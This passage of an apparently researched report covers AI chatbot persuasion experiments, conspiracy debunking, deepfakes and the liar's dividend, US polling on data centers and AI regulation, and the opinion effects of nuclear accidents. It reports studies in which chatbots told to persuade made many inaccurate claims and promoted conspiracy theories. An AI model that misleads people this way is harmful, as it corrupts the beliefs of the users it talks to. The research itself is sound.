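People's opinions of candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarizes similar experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. Americans probably had less to learn about Trump, who had been running for president or in office for most of the previous decade. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots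 Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

The chatbots persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. In the British study, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts, the chatbots became far less persuasive.

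The same instruction, to concentrate on facts, made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the British study were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the share was 62% under that instruction and 78% under others. The instruction also raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to over 25. At 25 claims, a listener would hear roughly 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 and 2 under other instructions.

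The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both studies, suspects that a model required to keep producing factual claims runs out of true ones.

The speed at which AI writes also matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points. The debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

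This makes persuasion inexpensive for anyone who can get people to talk to a chatbot, including a company defending its own product. But most participants in these experiments were paid to take part, and Rand points out that getting people to engage is hard. The figures show how much AI can persuade willing listeners, but not how many people will listen.

### Whether true claims have an advantage

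A public that changes its mind easily is better at correcting mistakes only if true claims persuade it more than false ones do. Otherwise, a chatbot can talk people out of supporting a good decision as easily as a bad one.

The first results were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence for their beliefs with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Follow-up experiments that varied the conversations suggested that they worked mainly by presenting facts and evidence, although psychologists had long thought such beliefs met emotional needs and resisted facts.

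People had been rebutting the old theories in that study for decades. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of two attacks, the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, the conversations lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else. They also lowered belief more than a written list of the known facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. Republicans held the theories more strongly, but the effect did not differ reliably between the parties.

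In the Trump experiment, almost nothing was known about the gunman, so the chatbot had few facts to offer and relied more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. This is worrying because the same conversation would probably have lowered people's belief that officials were hiding something even if they really were. Early reports of a true scandal can look much like a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot that encourages patience about both will slow the public's response to real wrongdoing.

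The debunking chatbot had mixed effects on later beliefs. When police found a second gunman two months after the first attempt on Trump, people who had talked to it had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. In the Kirk experiment, talking to the chatbot made no difference to later beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church.

Chatbots can spread false beliefs almost as well as they correct them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, nearly always a false one. The researchers then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

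| What the chatbot ran on | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the truth had no clear advantage on average. People even rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. The third row shows that simply instructing the model to stick to accurate information can restore most of the truth's advantage, partly because the model then sometimes ended up arguing against the theory.

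A further experiment with four newer models showed that whether a chatbot favors the truth depends on how its developer trains it. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. All four companies have since released newer models, so these results don't show how their current products compare.

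Two other findings are more encouraging. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking also lowered the share of people who said they would post in support of the theory by about 24 points, while no chatbot arguing for a theory raised it by more than 9. But everyone in the study received the corrections immediately, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never see one.

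Accurate claims can also mislead. The chatbot in the third row still persuaded some people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Broockman and Kalla found the same problem on cable news, where viewers could watch mostly true reports every night and not learn how the president had handled the pandemic. A fact-checker who examines claims one at a time will miss this.

How much a chatbot can influence people, in either direction, depends on how much they trust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT corrected misconceptions about economics less often among people who saw it as politically biased. A party leader who calls a chatbot partisan could therefore weaken its corrections among the supporters who need them most, just as Trump's attacks on CNN were meant to weaken CNN's influence on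 his supporters.

### Calling real evidence fake

AI can also make true reports easier to deny. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters who keep seeing AI-made campaign advertisements will start to doubt real footage. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit that dishonest politicians get from such doubt the "liar's dividend".

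*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that measured whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. Participants learned of real scandals involving four politicians, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while another blamed political opponents and asked supporters to stand by him.

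Both versions raised support for the politician across party lines when people had read about the scandal in text. They worked better than silence or an apology, but only about as well as a plain denial, or slightly better. This suggests that much of the benefit came from denying the story, which politicians could do long before AI. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

The statements mostly failed when the evidence was on video, although the appeal to supporters worked in one of the two experiments that used it. Video may not remain this hard to deny, because realistic fakes have become cheap and common since Schiff and colleagues published their results in February 2024. Viewers have good reason to believe a video if they think a convincing fake would be hard to make, but less reason once they know that anyone can make one in minutes.

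A case from Sudan shows how this defense could weaken. A public figure named Ardol dismissed a genuine recording as AI-made, pointing out that anyone could now imitate a voice. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that most people rejected his claim because they thought the recording's inside jokes and local slang were beyond what AI could produce at the time. This reasoning will become less reliable as AI gets better at both. The study also found lower trust in Ardol's post than in one containing an actual deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person), which could reflect doubt about either the recording or Ardol himself.

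The liar's dividend matters less where evidence comes from records that outsiders can check. If an agency's own files list the 3,000 households it cut off, the governor can't easily dismiss the evidence as a deepfake. Leaked recordings and phone videos are easier to dismiss this way.

### How many people AI reaches

Few Americans used or planned to use AI to prepare for the 2026 midterm elections. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

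Some of these people may have received wrong answers. If all of the 12% asked one question about how to vote, and one answer in ten was wrong (an assumed rate), about one adult in eighty would have got a wrong answer. People could lose their votes this way in a close race. But errors about voting procedures are weak evidence of how accurately chatbots describe what a politician or company has done, and that accuracy matters more for correcting mistakes.

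Advertising reaches people who never ask for it. AI-made ads spread during the 2026 campaign, and some were misleading. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) examines a conservative group's ads that distorted the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas.

Such ads may change few votes. Field experiments on partisan advertising and campaign contact have found average effects on votes indistinguishable from zero, and AI makes an ad cheaper without necessarily making it more convincing. Fakes can also be common yet reach few people. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, examined 187,778 posts on three social media sites and found that 5.9% of the election-related images were deepfakes. Most were harmless, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. AI tools had improved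 by the 2026 American campaign, so the Canadian figures may already be out of date.

### Whether AI helps or hurts

So far, AI probably helps people reach evidence slightly more than it hinders them. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are using one that nobody has instructed to campaign, and even the campaigning chatbots in Britain made mostly accurate claims. In both parties, talking with a chatbot reduces false beliefs more than reading a list of facts does. The harms people fear most, deepfakes and false claims that real evidence is fake, have had small or uncertain effects where researchers have measured them.

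The benefit is small because a chatbot mostly answers the questions people ask it. A Fox viewer who has never heard that the government mishandled something has no reason to ask about it. Television and social media show people stories they weren't looking for, and a scandal can't spread without that exposure.

If 21% of adults ask a chatbot about the screening program and each moves 9 points against it, overall support drops by about 1.9 points. If 40% of that effect remains after a month, the drop is then less than a point. If the company that built the program has the chatbot defend it equally persuasively in a third of those conversations, the immediate drop shrinks to 0.6 points. These figures assume that the people who ask are typical, which they probably aren't.

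The balance could change quickly because a few companies decide what their chatbots will argue for, and Costello and Pelrine's results show how much that decision matters. If more people rely on chatbots for news, a change in one company's instructions to its chatbot could affect more people than any television channel does.

Any fall since the 1970s in how much public opinion responds to evidence could mean that people reason worse, or only that they no longer watch the same evening news. Nobody yet has the measurements to tell which. Researchers would need records of what people watched and read, not just their recollections, to determine how many people in each party heard of a particular event and how soon. They would then need to compare people who heard with similar people who didn't, event by event, over many years.

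The largest gap in the chatbot research concerns ordinary use. In the experiments, researchers told models what to argue, whereas most people ask open questions and may phrase them to get the answer they want. A useful study would record, with users' consent, the answers chatbots give supporters of each party about their own side's failures, then follow those people for months as they also hear from rivals. Schiff and colleagues' video experiments need repeating with viewers who know what current AI can produce. None of these studies was designed to test what a chatbot tells people about harm caused by the company that made it, which is the case that matters most when the public has to judge a decision about deploying AI.

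## How opinion about AI has moved

During 2026, Americans turned sharply against having data centers near their homes, while their expectations of AI as a whole changed much less. Measuring such changes requires asking the same question more than once, which few pollsters did about AI until recently. In their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) named the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in the research.

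Comparing answers to different questions is a poor way to track opinion. In early March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed AI data centers in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 49% for roughly the same weeks. One answer option seems to explain most of the gap. Annenberg, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's poll and 72% in Gallup's, where nearly everyone took a side. Comparing Gallup's figure for March with Annenberg's 61% for the summer would suggest that opposition fell, but Annenberg's own figures show that it rose by about 12 points.

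### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg figures come from a panel survey of American adults. The first wave ran from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and the second from June 16 to July 19. Each had about 1,300 participants, and 1,241 people took part in both. The last column of the table gives the average change among those 1,241, so it differs slightly from the gap between the first two columns.

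| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in the same people, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| Supports new data centers in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |

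Opposition also became more intense. The share of people who strongly opposed local data centers rose from 31% to 44%, while the share who somewhat opposed them fell from 18% to 16%.

The same people answered both times, so a change in the mix of respondents can't explain the rise, though it may explain some of the changes in other polls. The intervals for the last two questions include zero, so the panel doesn't show whether those opinions moved. Demand for regulation could have risen by as much as 7 points, but a rise as large as the one in opposition to data centers is very unlikely.

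Being asked about data centers in March may make panel members pay more attention to news about them in April, which would shift their opinions more than the country's. But ordinary polls found changes at least as large. In Politico/Public First polling, opposition to a data center within three miles of people's homes rose from 28% in January to 41% in July (the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 2026). A Heatmap Pro survey found a bigger jump, from 42% to 71% in nine months (Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*).

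### What a correlation of 0.55 can show

Annenberg also reports a correlation of 0.55 between people's spring and summer answers about data centers. This measures how well people kept the same order, from most to least opposed. It would be 1 if the order hadn't changed and 0 if the spring answers didn't help predict the summer ones.

The correlation measures whether people kept their positions relative to one another, so it can't show whether the average moved, as it did in the 12-point rise. If everyone had moved one step toward opposition, the correlation would have been 1 despite a large change in the average. It would have dropped if some supporters and an equal number of opponents had traded places, which would have left the average unchanged.

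Nor does it show how many people really changed their minds. People give somewhat different answers to the same question on different days, because they misread it, feel torn or hardly care. Statisticians describe this with a question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. If reliability is the same in both waves, then:

observed correlation = reliability × correlation between true opinions

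If the reliability were 0.7, the correlation between true opinions would be 0.55 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.79. If it were 0.55, the correlation would be 1, meaning that nobody had changed rank and all the apparent movement was noise. As a rough comparison, the correlation was 0.64 for Annenberg's question about AI's expected effect on the country and 0.56 for its question about how much people had heard about AI, even though average answers to both barely moved. Opinions on data centers were therefore only a little less stable than answers to these other questions about AI.

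A third wave would help separate real changes in opinion from noise. Noise lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same amount, but real changes accumulate, so they would make the first and third waves match less well than neighboring ones. Knowing how many people moved in each direction would also help. A net rise of 12.5 points could mean that 12.5% of people became opponents and no one stopped being an opponent, or that 22.5% became opponents and 10% stopped.

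### Whether the parties moved together

In the panel, opposition to a local data center rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The odds of opposition grew by a factor of about 1.7 among Democrats and 1.8 among Republicans, which is as similar as one could expect from samples of this size. Republican opposition rose while a Republican administration was trying to speed up construction. Opposition among independents went from 51% to 53%, but the panel included only about 160 of them, too few to tell whether they differed from everyone else.

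In the Politico poll, by contrast, opposition rose between January and July from 33% to 53% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters. The odds of opposition grew by a factor of 2.3 in the first group and 1.4 in the second, and the gap between the groups widened from 7 points to 20.

Several differences between the polls could explain the disagreement. Politico's asked about a specific distance, grouped people by their last vote instead of their party, and began earlier. Much of the shift among Democrats may have come in January and February, before Annenberg's first interviews, with Republicans following in the spring. Monthly figures for each party could test this. But neither party became friendlier to data centers in either survey, so there is no sign of backfire.

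### Slower changes in views of AI

Americans' general views of AI improved and then worsened between 2023 and 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports results from surveys by Gallup and Bentley University. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In 2026, 52% thought it did equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% thought it did more good than harm.

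Opinion among the public as a whole cooled in 2026, undoing the earlier improvement without setting a new low. Among adults aged 18 to 29, however, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share of this group that trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Among all adults, that trust fell from 31% to 27% over the same year, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

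Gallup found that opinion of AI cooled from one year to the next, while expectations of AI in the Annenberg panel stayed flat over four months. Most of the cooling may have happened before February, which would explain the difference. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this reading. At the end of September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though public warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news shortly before.

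Demand for regulation has grown modestly. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that change would be about four points.

The importance people gave to AI changed much more. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, still far behind inflation at 61%. Yet this growth could affect politicians more than any change in beliefs. In the simple model of verdicts used earlier, if AI's weight in a voter's judgment triples, the same bad news about AI does three times as much damage to the politician she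 blames.

Most Americans in both parties are already wary of AI. Labow reports that in September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making those companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Figures this high create a measurement problem because they have little room to rise, whereas presidential approval among the opposing party has little room to fall. If a serious accident persuaded half of the remaining 14% to support safety standards, the poll would move by only 7 points. Questions that make people choose between options with different drawbacks leave more room for movement. When Quinnipiac offered several options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful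 systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred slowing down.

### Evidence or mood

The turn against data centers could reflect evidence about their effects or a broader unease about AI. Direct experience explains little of it, because only 8% of opponents live near a data center (Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). The rest know data centers mostly from the news, campaigners or other people. Living near one may still affect opinion, but measuring that effect requires knowing how many Americans live near one. If that share is also 8%, neighbors are as likely as everyone else to be opponents.

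Secondhand evidence can legitimately inform opinion, and beliefs about the facts have changed. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) shows that the number of Americans who see data centers as a drain on resources grew between January and July. Many people also had no firm opinion. In the spring, 26% of the Annenberg panel were unsure how AI would affect household utility bills, so new information should have moved them more than people with settled views.

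However, people may have turned against data centers first and then adopted beliefs that fit that view. To establish the order, researchers would have to ask the same people about their beliefs and their opposition at several points. They would also have to compare those beliefs with measured water use and electricity prices to learn whether the public is well informed or is responding to exaggerated claims.

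Seb Wride, a pollster at Public First, told the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) that opposition to data centers "is reflecting growing concern about AI in general" (ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026)). On this view, objecting to a data center gives people a way to act on that concern, since they can't vote on an AI model.

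The Annenberg results are hard to reconcile with that, because opposition to data centers rose by 12 points while general concern didn't grow. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But heavy users opposed a local data center almost as often as nonusers, at 60% and 64%. That gap should be much larger if people opposed data centers mainly because they feared AI. Wride could reply that people's existing worry needed time to turn into opposition to data centers, and a survey that starts in February can't rule that out.

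Mood probably explains more of the general unease. In the Navigator poll, 49% of people who felt bad about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who felt confident. Some of this gap may come from gloom about money carrying over to AI. But someone with an insecure job has more to lose from automation, so the gap could also reflect a sensible judgment about risk.

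In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving fell by 7 points between 2023 and 2026, with similar falls for financial and medical advice. Americans remained about as worried about harm from AI as in 2023. They seem to judge AI's abilities separately from its harms, because if they had simply soured on AI, they should have rated its abilities lower as well.

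### What information does, and what experience doesn't

Polls can't separate the effects of evidence from everything else that happens between two interviews. An experiment in February 2023 did so by hiring American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Researchers first asked the workers how they felt about using algorithms instead of officials to make public decisions, such as who gets food stamps and where police patrol. Three days later, they invited the workers to do another task.

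The researchers randomly varied who assigned the work, whether a worker got the better-paid version of the task, and what the worker then read. Some workers learned that an algorithm had made the assignment, while others learned that a named member of staff had. Everyone had the same task of rating eight comments by experts, but depending on the group, the comments were mostly favorable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers again about algorithms in government. In all, 1,502 people finished.

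Workers who read favorable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI for food stamps also changed, while views on using it for parole and restraining orders hardly did. Favorable comments increased support among people who started out skeptical, and critical comments reduced it among people who started out supportive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept only the evidence they like.

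Having an algorithm for a boss did not change these opinions about government, even among workers whom it had turned down for the better pay. They had noticed the algorithm, since 73% correctly recalled that it had made the decision, and they were less satisfied and put in less effort than workers who dealt with a person.

This suggests that, in the invented welfare-screening program, a household that lost its payments might not turn against automated screening in general, while an auditor's report could change the views of people the program never affected. But the workers had at most $2 at stake. Losing a month's income would be a far stronger experience, and the experiment can't show how that would change people's views.

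The experiment provides limited evidence about opinion in 2026. The researchers paid the workers to read the comments and think about them, as in most of the persuasion experiments described earlier. Only 15% of the workers had heard of ChatGPT, which was then a few months old. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly at the start, and the researchers warned that people might be less open to information once the parties had taken sides.

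Critical comments had little effect on people who were already skeptical. That may help explain why the warnings in September 2026 did not visibly change Quinnipiac's figures. People who already expect harm have less to learn from bad news, even if they are paying attention to it.

### Warnings that worry people and warnings that move them to act

Campaigners want to know which facts about AI lead people to do something. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposed experiments on this in Britain and the United States. In the British trial, published in March 2026, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, assigned at random, and then said how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. (These are index scores, not percentages of people.)

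*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, and extinction also came last there. The strongest messages were about jobs and children, unlike in the other study. Which messages are strongest may depend on the country, the wording and what was in the news.

More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. This is better evidence than a stated intention, although it doesn't show how many would have signed without reading anything. The low score for extinction doesn't mean that people dismiss the risk, since 73% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People can have that concern without knowing what to do about it, much as most of the Kenyan parents didn't know how to address a problem at their children's school. Concern about a planned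 data center is easier to act on because there is a public meeting on a set date.

In experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. They were testing some critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

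A much smaller study seems to show that people can change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI within an hour. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after it. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome rose from 50% to 70%.

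The jump looks bigger than it was because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from one to the next. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

The study is weak evidence about the public, mainly because its participants had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys, and those who liked the talk may have been more willing to fill in the second one. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him. Nobody surveyed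 the participants again a few weeks later, by which time the effect of most persuasive messages has shrunk.

Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This is consistent with better evidence that people who know less about a subject generally change their views more when they hear about it. But the groups are tiny, and the result would be the same whether the talk was right or wrong.

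### Party cues about AI

How people respond to evidence about AI could change if the parties take clear and opposite positions. Naming politicians in a question already widens the gap between the parties. In the spring wave, as first published in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. When the survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 75 points when the question was about the economy, which the parties have fought over for generations.

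The two questions were different, so comparing the answers doesn't isolate the effect of party cues. A Republican could want stricter rules and still expect Harris to write bad ones. The answers do show that Republicans and Democrats can share a concern about AI but disagree sharply over who should deal with it. A harmful decision might lead both parties to want new rules, while each blamed the other's politicians.

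To test directly whether party leaders sway opinion on AI, researchers would tell a random half of their participants that Trump, or the Democratic leadership, supports a particular AI rule, then compare their views with the other half's. Results from such a test in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) comes closest, but it concerns the influence of experts, not party leaders. In two experiments, telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for AI, much as Anthony Fauci's endorsement raised support for a vaccine.

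Politicians may have divided over AI before voters did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that in 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of regulating AI in general and of specific measures, such as checking hiring software for bias. If voters were now copying their leaders, the gap between the parties should be growing. In the Annenberg panel, the gap in the share who said the government had done too little hardly changed, from 24 points in the spring to 22 in the summer.

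One possible reason is that neither party has much authority on the subject. When the Associated Press and NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said they trusted neither. Large majorities of both parties' supporters also wanted the government to keep AI under human control. They disagreed more about whether it should limit damage to the environment and whether it should compete with other countries, and party cues would probably influence opinion on those issues first.

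Data centers may soon provide a natural test of whether Republicans follow Trump's lead. In a Truth Social post, Trump attacked communities that block them (TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026)). If Republicans follow him, their opposition to data centers should fall in later polls while Democrats' opposition holds steady or rises. Republicans had already moved 15 points away from his administration's policy by July, but a policy that many people never hear about is a weaker cue than a direct attack by the president.

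### Outside the United States

Nothing comparable to the Annenberg panel seems to exist for other countries. The broadest recent study is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with randomly varied features. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first.

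The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from zero in China. Across the seven countries combined, people's position on the left or right made no difference. This is compatible with the American polls, in which the parties differ, because being on the left in China or Brazil has little to do with being a Democrat. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects, but a one-time survey can't test this.

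British surveys suggest growing unease, though they measure it less well than the American ones. In June 2026, 42% of British adults said they deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly because of worries about privacy and security (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026). RAi UK (2026), the university's partner in the survey, says people are becoming more cautious, but one survey can't show that without an earlier one for comparison.

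Public First describes the opposition to data centers as "uniquely American" for now. Britons worry about AI too, which is one more reason to doubt that the opposition simply expresses fear of AI. But Americans have seen far more data center construction, and people elsewhere may react the same way when someone proposes one near them.

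## What accidents and shocks do to opinion about a technology

A serious accident might change opinion about AI faster than several years of ordinary news. Nuclear power has the longest record of how accidents affect support for a technology, because pollsters asked about it before and after each of its three best-known disasters. Some shifts in opinion lasted a decade or more, and others disappeared within a year. Government responses depended only partly on how far opinion had moved.

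### Three nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but for several days nobody knew whether worse would follow, and more than 100,000 people left the area. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan.

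Polls by CBS, some of them with The New York Times, asked Americans after each accident whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

| Poll | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69% | 21% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% | 41% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% | 59% |
| July 2008 | 57% | 34% |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43% | 50% |

These large drops may overstate the accidents' effect, because the "before" polls are old. Approval could have slipped for other reasons in the 21 months before Three Mile Island, or in the seven years between the 1979 and 1986 polls. In ABC News and Washington Post polls, which had a more recent baseline for Chernobyl, opposition to new plants rose from 67% in 1985 to 78% just after the explosion. That is a modest change for the worst accident in the industry's history, though opposition had limited room to grow. Americans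 also had a fair reason to discount the news, because no American power company used the Soviet reactor's design.

The Three Mile Island accident had a lasting effect on support for nuclear power. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of polls in 1994 and found that support recovered a little within months but never returned to its earlier level, and that opponents outnumbered supporters by the early 1980s. The accident may not have been the only cause. Power companies were already canceling reactors before the 1979 accident because costs were rising, so people had other reasons to turn against nuclear power.

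Fukushima had a much briefer effect in the United States. Gallup had finished its annual poll on nuclear energy a few days before the tsunami, and 57% of Americans were in favor. A year later the figure was again 57%. Support then fell to 44% by 2016, during a period when oil and gas were cheap and there was no other major accident, and reached 61% in 2025. Energy prices seem to have affected American opinion in those years more than Fukushima did.

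British opinion recovered even faster. Support for new plants in Ipsos MORI's polls fell from 47% in late 2010 to 36% in June 2011, but had risen to 50% by December. In Japan, where the accident forced people from their homes, the shift lasted about twelve years. In regular polls by the Asahi Shimbun newspaper, supporters of restarting idle reactors first outnumbered opponents in February 2023, by 51% to 42%, after the war in Ukraine had pushed up energy prices.

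### Why countries reacted differently

In the weeks after the Fukushima accident, WIN-Gallup International, a polling network separate from the American company Gallup, surveyed people in 47 countries. Support for nuclear energy fell from 62% to 39% in Japan, from 34% to 26% in Germany, and from 66% to 58% in France. The "before" figures come from asking people after the accident what they used to think. People often misremember their old opinions as closer to their new ones, so the true shifts may have been larger.

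Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and in June parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors running.

At least by these figures, German voters reacted no more strongly than French ones. But most Germans already disliked nuclear power before the accident, the Green Party had campaigned against it for thirty years, and an important state election was two weeks away. The accident gave that majority a reason to press its opposition, whereas most people in France still favored nuclear power afterward.

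European countries had also responded differently to Chernobyl. West German authorities warned people about contaminated milk and vegetables, while French officials played down the fallout. Italians voted in November 1987 to restrict nuclear power, with more than 70% in favour on each of three questions, and Italy soon closed its plants. People were responding to what their governments and newspapers told them as well as to the explosion, and the size of the accident alone would not have predicted any of these results.

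### Attention and openings for change

Even a large change in opinion may achieve little if people lose interest before anyone acts on it. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described what he called the issue-attention cycle, which has five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event makes people notice, and they are confident that society can solve the problem.
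3. They learn what a solution would cost, including to themselves.
4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over the news.
5. Attention stays low, though higher than at the start, and the agencies and programs created in the second stage carry on working.

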